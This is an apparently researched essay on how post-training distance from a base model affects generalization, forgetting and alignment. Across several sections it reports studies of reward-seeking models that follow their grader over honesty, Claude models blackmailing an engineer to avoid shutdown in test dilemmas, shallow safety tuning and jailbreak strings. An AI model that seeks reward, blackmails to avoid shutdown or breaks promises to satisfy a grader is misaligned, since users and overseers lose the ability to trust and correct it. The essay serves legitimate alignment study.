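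Odd strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests are a different problem. Marks and colleagues treat them as bugs that corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, as being drunk might impair an author's writing of a character. This may be right, and if so, even a good Assistant character doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests when a prompt contains such strings.

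### Traits that travel with the reward

Reinforcement learning can change behaviour that the reward never mentions, without any shift in character. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure a trait of a response, such as flattery, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Since ω averages 1 over the old responses, the change in the average trait is

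E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω] · E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation for a trait that depends only on the text. A trait becomes more common if training favours responses that have it, whatever the reason. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are flattering, so 40% are flattering overall. A training step that makes right answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong answers 0.8 times as likely raises the share of flattering answers to 44%. If training continues until every answer is right, the share is 60% in the model that stays closest to the original.

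Going from half right to always right takes 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the pretrained model. Removing the flattery as well raises this to 1.61 nats, because only a fifth of the original answers were both correct and free of flattery. A KL penalty therefore preserves whatever associations the pretrained model has between good performance and other traits.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on arithmetic questions with four options and a user hint suggesting one of them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. At 25%, a model that copies the hint does no better than guessing, but at 90% it is right nearly as often as a model that calculates, so the tuning data barely distinguish the two rules.

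They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 100 steps in each run, with three runs per setting. To measure sycophancy, they checked how much changing the hint changed the answer on 512 fresh questions with wrong hints. The sum of the estimated covariances closely tracked the measured change. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement confirms only that they could estimate its terms from samples.

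Calculating ω also requires the model from after each step, so the equation can show which traits are spreading during training but cannot predict beforehand what a model will do on new prompts. For Welsh prompts, one would need to know how training on English changes the probabilities of Welsh responses, which is the original question.

### More varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for separating the pressures that make a trait spread. The team checked it across several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. One prediction is that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

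Training on more environments can favour a general strategy over environment-specific ones, even if the model tries the general one less often. Suppose a model tries a strategy specific to each environment in 1% of its attempts there. In 0.01% of attempts everywhere, it instead seeks reward by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Both strategies always succeed. Over a million attempts split evenly across environments, training reinforces reward-seeking 100 times. With 10 environments, it reinforces each specific strategy 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it reinforces each of them only 10 times, less often than reward-seeking.

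By this count, a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to get ahead. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off between how rare reward-seeking is at the start and how varied the environments must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start, so a low prior probability is only a partial defence.

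Varied tuning data eliminate many rules with odd exceptions. But they don't distinguish between two general rules, such as "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards", unless some environments reward following one and not the other.

The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers.

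### Changing the prior

Staying close to the pretrained model favours aligned behaviour only if the aligned rule requires a smaller change from that model than every unwanted rule that fits the tuning data about as well. To judge this, developers would need to know what their base model associates with the behaviour they reward. If tuning is close to conditioning, they could get a rough preview by putting some of the tuning examples in the base model's prompt and asking unrelated questions. This preview would miss rare characters. A character with a prior probability of one in a million would hardly ever appear in samples, but a few tuning examples that fit it far better than the alternatives could make it dominant.

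Developers can also change the associations through the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues (2026, cited in Marks and colleagues) increased the share of pretraining text describing AI systems that behave badly, and the tuned assistant behaved worse. More text about well-behaved AI systems had the opposite effect. This is direct evidence that two models can differ after later training because their priors differed.

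Anthropic has used the same idea between pretraining and tuning by training on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Geodesic's researchers also focus on the properties a model has just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. PAC-Bayes bounds still hold when the prior is changed in this way, as long as the changes do not depend on the tuning sample.

The mixture gives an idea of how much such a change can achieve. Suppose better pretraining data cut the malicious character's weight from 1% to 0.1%, a reduction of 3.3 bits. Each example of planted insecure code favours the malicious character over the honest one by a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits, so a single example more than cancels the improvement. But if the tuning data fit both characters equally well, the tenfold reduction remains after any amount of tuning.

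Some traits that developers want rarely appear in existing text. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside many copies of oneself. Few people or fictional characters are like this, and many fictional AI systems are the opposite. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. For traits like these, staying close to a model of human writing hinders developers unless they first add text about the kind of character they want.

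## Do models that stay closer to the base keep their tuned behaviour better?

On prompts outside the tuning data, developers usually want tuning to preserve some behaviour and change other behaviour. For example, a model tuned to refuse dangerous requests in English should still write code as well as before, but it should also refuse dangerous requests in Welsh. Staying close to the starting model could help with the first aim and hinder the second, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

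### Keeping old abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with many learning rates and other settings. The reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, coding and instruction following. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

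At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a lot. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. The researchers found the same trade-off when they repeated the supervised runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

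To find what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed a task small enough for thousands of runs. They trained a three-layer network to label each handwritten digit with any digit that was also odd or also even, so "4" was a correct answer for a picture of a 2. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. The table shows how well a curve fitted to each measure of change predicts the forgetting. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

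| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, but the penalized direction predicted it almost as well. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones caused a lot. This is a problem for the argument that staying close to the base model makes tuned behaviour generalize, because a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise measures closeness by how far the weights move.

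For the language models, the R² for KL(base ‖ tuned) was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. That may be right, but forgetting could also have other causes.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was already a tuned model, and models learn to follow instructions largely through tuning. The experiment is therefore some evidence that staying close to a tuned model helps preserve its tuned behaviour during further training. It did not test whether that behaviour generalized to new kinds of prompt.

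### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B a tenth of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Of the models that are always right, the one closest to the base still uses A and B in a ratio of 5 to 1. Its KL(tuned ‖ base) is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If developers instead train on demonstrations that all use method B, the resulting model is just as accurate, but its KL is 2.30 nats.

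Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution nearest the base model. The proof assumes that each update fits the model as closely as possible to its own correct answers. Ordinary gradient steps don't always do this, as the earlier example of rich-get-richer dynamics showed.

The researchers also tested whether this advantage came from training on the model's own answers or from penalizing wrong ones. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods that covered every combination of the two. Both methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to its starting point and caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalized wrong answers.

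In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed only the labels. They calculated which correct labels for the digit task would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. The outputs a model learns seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

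### Support and a challenge from 2026

*GFT* (2026), which introduces a training method of the same name, reports results consistent with this account. In its experiments on a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning led to the largest KL divergence from the base model and the largest drops in performance on other benchmarks, while reinforcement learning and GFT stayed close to the base and lost little. This confirms the ranking, but three methods are too few to test how closely forgetting follows KL.

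Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause severe forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models learned from demonstrations written by Qwen3-32B, and Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training data, the Qwen model trained on demonstrations beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that the demonstrations suited a model from the same family better. This fits the KL account, since a model has to change less to imitate text to which it already assigns high probability.

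A toy model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows how imitation can erase an old behaviour. The network mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one, with weight 1 − w. If the two barely overlap, the loss on new examples alone is, up to a constant,

−ln(1 − w)

which is lowest at w = 0. The old behaviour disappears even though the network could have kept it. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, the loss becomes

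−λ · ln w − (1 − λ) · ln(1 − w)

which is lowest at w = λ. Mixing in 5% old examples therefore keeps the old behaviour at a weight of 5%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does better in this model, but partly because the paper gives it a target that already includes the old behaviour.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, challenge the idea that output KL explains forgetting. They also tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and reinforcement learning again preserved more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, but this time it led to a larger output KL from the base model. They then looked for the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) that the chemistry answers depended on. The reinforcement learning model kept about 68% of the heads that the base model had relied on, and the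 supervised model kept about 52%. They suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less because it preserves more of these heads.

This result conflicts less with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding than it appears to. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the old benchmarks, while the earlier study measured it on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they did not compare the two training methods from the same starting point. Still, their result suggests that a model's output on a prompt can change a lot without the model losing the underlying ability, perhaps because it words its correct answers differently. The evidence comes from one small model and one training task.

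### Carrying new behaviour to new settings

The best evidence on the second outcome comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model working as an autonomous agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail him. In two others, the model is tempted to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

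Training on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test only to 15%. When the responses explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

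A dataset much less similar to the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to act. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the best result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit.

Other training on material unlike the test also carried over. The researchers trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

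Kutasov and colleagues do not report how far any of these models moved from its starting point. The advice dataset was much smaller, so it may have moved the model less than the look-alike dilemmas did. That would fit the view that models closer to the base keep their tuned behaviour better, but the number of training tokens is a poor measure of distance, and the two datasets also differed in content.

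One of their comparisons suggests that content matters more. In the last step of writing the advice data, Claude revised each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, and with the rest of the process unchanged, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A developer who looked only at how much the model had changed might not have been able to tell which version would behave better.

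The failures do seem related to the pretrained model. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in unfamiliar settings, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the tuned model failed in settings where it was still too much like the pretrained model.

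Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of someone who works closely with the models, but it does not include a failure rate.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. The agents worked on several safety benchmarks at once, which may have helped them avoid fixes that suited only one test. These results show that tuned behaviour can generalize, at least for problems that researchers can already measure well.

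### The same tuning from different starting points

If the starting model determines how tuned behaviour generalizes, changing that model should change the result even when the tuning data stay the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models on documents about how an assistant should behave, after pretraining but before tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical tuning.

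Like the results of Tice and colleagues, this shows that the prior matters. But it is not a reason to stay close to the prior in general, because two models could move equally far from their own priors and still end up with different values.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with the documents that Tice and colleagues used. Training on stories and articles about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings resembling those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI systems.

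These results seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models and documents, and Anthropic's later training targeted harmlessness while OpenAI's targeted reasoning. Any of these factors could explain the difference in results, so it is too early to assume that a better starting model will still matter after long training on other tasks.

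### Later checkpoints and the grader

A model can also behave well throughout training for a reason that later stops applying. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the o3 experiment on whether models follow their grader. The reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint (saved version) and trained each copy on one of two matching sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

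The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early checkpoint's rate by 16 percentage points and the late one's by 78. Across 14 coding-style tests, later checkpoints also matched the grader's supposed preference more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed much less during training.

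The team implanted these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

The later checkpoint was less trustworthy and further from the base model, but it had also had more practice at earning reward and may have been better at reasoning about graders. The experiment orders the checkpoints by training progress, so it can't separate these possible causes. The comparison between two copies of the same checkpoint has fewer confounds. The matching documents probably moved both copies by similar amounts, yet one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%, so the difference must come mostly from the content of the documents.

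### Where in a response the change sits

The same output KL can come from a small change at every token or a large change at a few. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence that cannot exceed ln 2.

More than 98% of token positions barely changed in SimpleRL, one of the tuned models. In DAPO, another tuned model, more than 83% barely changed even though its training had no KL penalty. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, but individual responses varied a lot. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

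The team then tested how much these few changes mattered on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The base model got about 8% of its attempts right and SimpleRL about 25%. The researchers generated solutions with the base model but used SimpleRL's choice of token where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Swapping about 38 tokens per response, or less than 4%, raised accuracy to 25%. Replacing about 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%. DAPO scored about 45%, and recovering nearly all of its gain took 280 tokens, still under 8% of the response.

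At positions with large changes, the tuned model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model could already do. However, the swaps relied on the tuned model to identify the important positions, so they do not show that the base model could have found those positions on its own.

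A low average KL per token can therefore hide a large change in behaviour, as it did with the agent that learned to send empty messages. These results come from mathematics problems and do not show whether concentrated changes generalize better or worse than spread-out ones.

Concentrated changes are more of a worry in safety tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied base and tuned versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and found that ordinary safety tuning often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, but if the model starts to comply with a harmful request, the tuning may do little to make it refuse later.

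A small example shows why output KL is a poor way to detect this. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal half the time. When it opens by complying, it changes course and refuses only 1% of the time. Now take two tuned models that both end up refusing 99.9% of requests:

- The deep model is the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. It makes every response that ends in refusal more likely by the same factor, including those that begin badly. After a compliant opening, it changes course 91% of the time.
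- The shallow model changes only how often it opens with a refusal. After a compliant opening, it still changes course just 1% of the time.

The deep model is slightly closer to the base than the shallow one, with an output KL of 0.675 nats versus 0.685, so a KL penalty doesn't explain why safety would be shallow. The likelier cause is that a model trained on its own responses soon stops producing bad openings and then gets almost no practice at recovering from them.

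Training can also affect later tokens in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety tuning suppresses each token of 200 unsafe responses. Averaged over three models, a staged training method suppressed them about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained this way were also more robust to attacks, so the safer models had changed more on unsafe text. That change would barely affect an output KL averaged over the tuned model's own responses, because the model would rarely write such text.

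### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Further training can also bring pretrained behaviour back. Ji and colleagues describe two tendencies in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). The first, resistance, is that training a model towards aligned behaviour is harder than training it back. They compared models from successive stages of tuning. For every model and dataset they tried, training a later model on the earlier stage's data gave a lower loss than training an earlier model on the later stage's data.

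The comparison uses different data for the two directions, so part of the gap could exist because one dataset is easier to predict.

Ji and colleagues explain the tendency in terms of data compression. Pretraining uses far more text than tuning, so the trained network reflects the pretraining text much more strongly than the tuning text.

The second tendency, rebound, is more directly relevant to distance from the base model. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with deeper alignment training return to pretrained behaviour faster when something disturbs them. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when they were then trained on bad ones.

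A model that starts with a higher rate of safe responses has more room to decline, so this doesn't necessarily favour light tuning that stays close to the base. If one model drops from 95% safe responses to 70% while another drops from 75% to 65%, the first has deteriorated faster but is still safer. A developer would need to know how safe the models are after the same harmful training, as well as how quickly they deteriorate.

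*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also suggests that new examples do the most damage when their target responses differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. This fits the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, since unlikely targets also move a model's output furthest. A company that wants to teach a safe assistant a new skill therefore has good reason to use examples close to how the assistant already writes. Staying close to the original pretrained model instead would not offer the same protection.

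### Separating distance from data

To show that closeness itself helps, an experiment has to change how far a model moves from the base without changing what it learns from. The table compares the main studies by this standard.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, supervised runs on one task | training data | learning rate, batch size and number of passes | old abilities |
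| Shenfeld and colleagues, digit task | images | labels, and through them the KL | old abilities |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, supervised against reinforcement learning | prompts | responses and method | old abilities |
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | tuning data | starting model | new behaviour |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice against look-alike dilemmas | starting model | training data | new behaviour |
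| Højmark and colleagues, early against late | training run | amount of training | following the grader |

Only the supervised runs in the first row vary distance with the same training data. In those runs, a higher learning rate moves the model further but also teaches it more of the new task, so the researchers compared models at equal accuracy. In the digit task, the labels changed along with the distance, but the forgetting curves for two arbitrary sets of labels coincided when the researchers plotted them against KL. This makes it more likely that distance was the important factor in the loss of old abilities.

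None of these studies makes the same comparison for new behaviour. A developer could do so by tuning one model several times on the same English refusals, changing only the strength of an output-KL penalty measured on those prompts alone. They would then keep the runs that refuse equally often on fresh English requests and test them in Welsh. If the models with the lowest KL refused most often in Welsh, that would support the argument from closeness in a way the theorem cannot.
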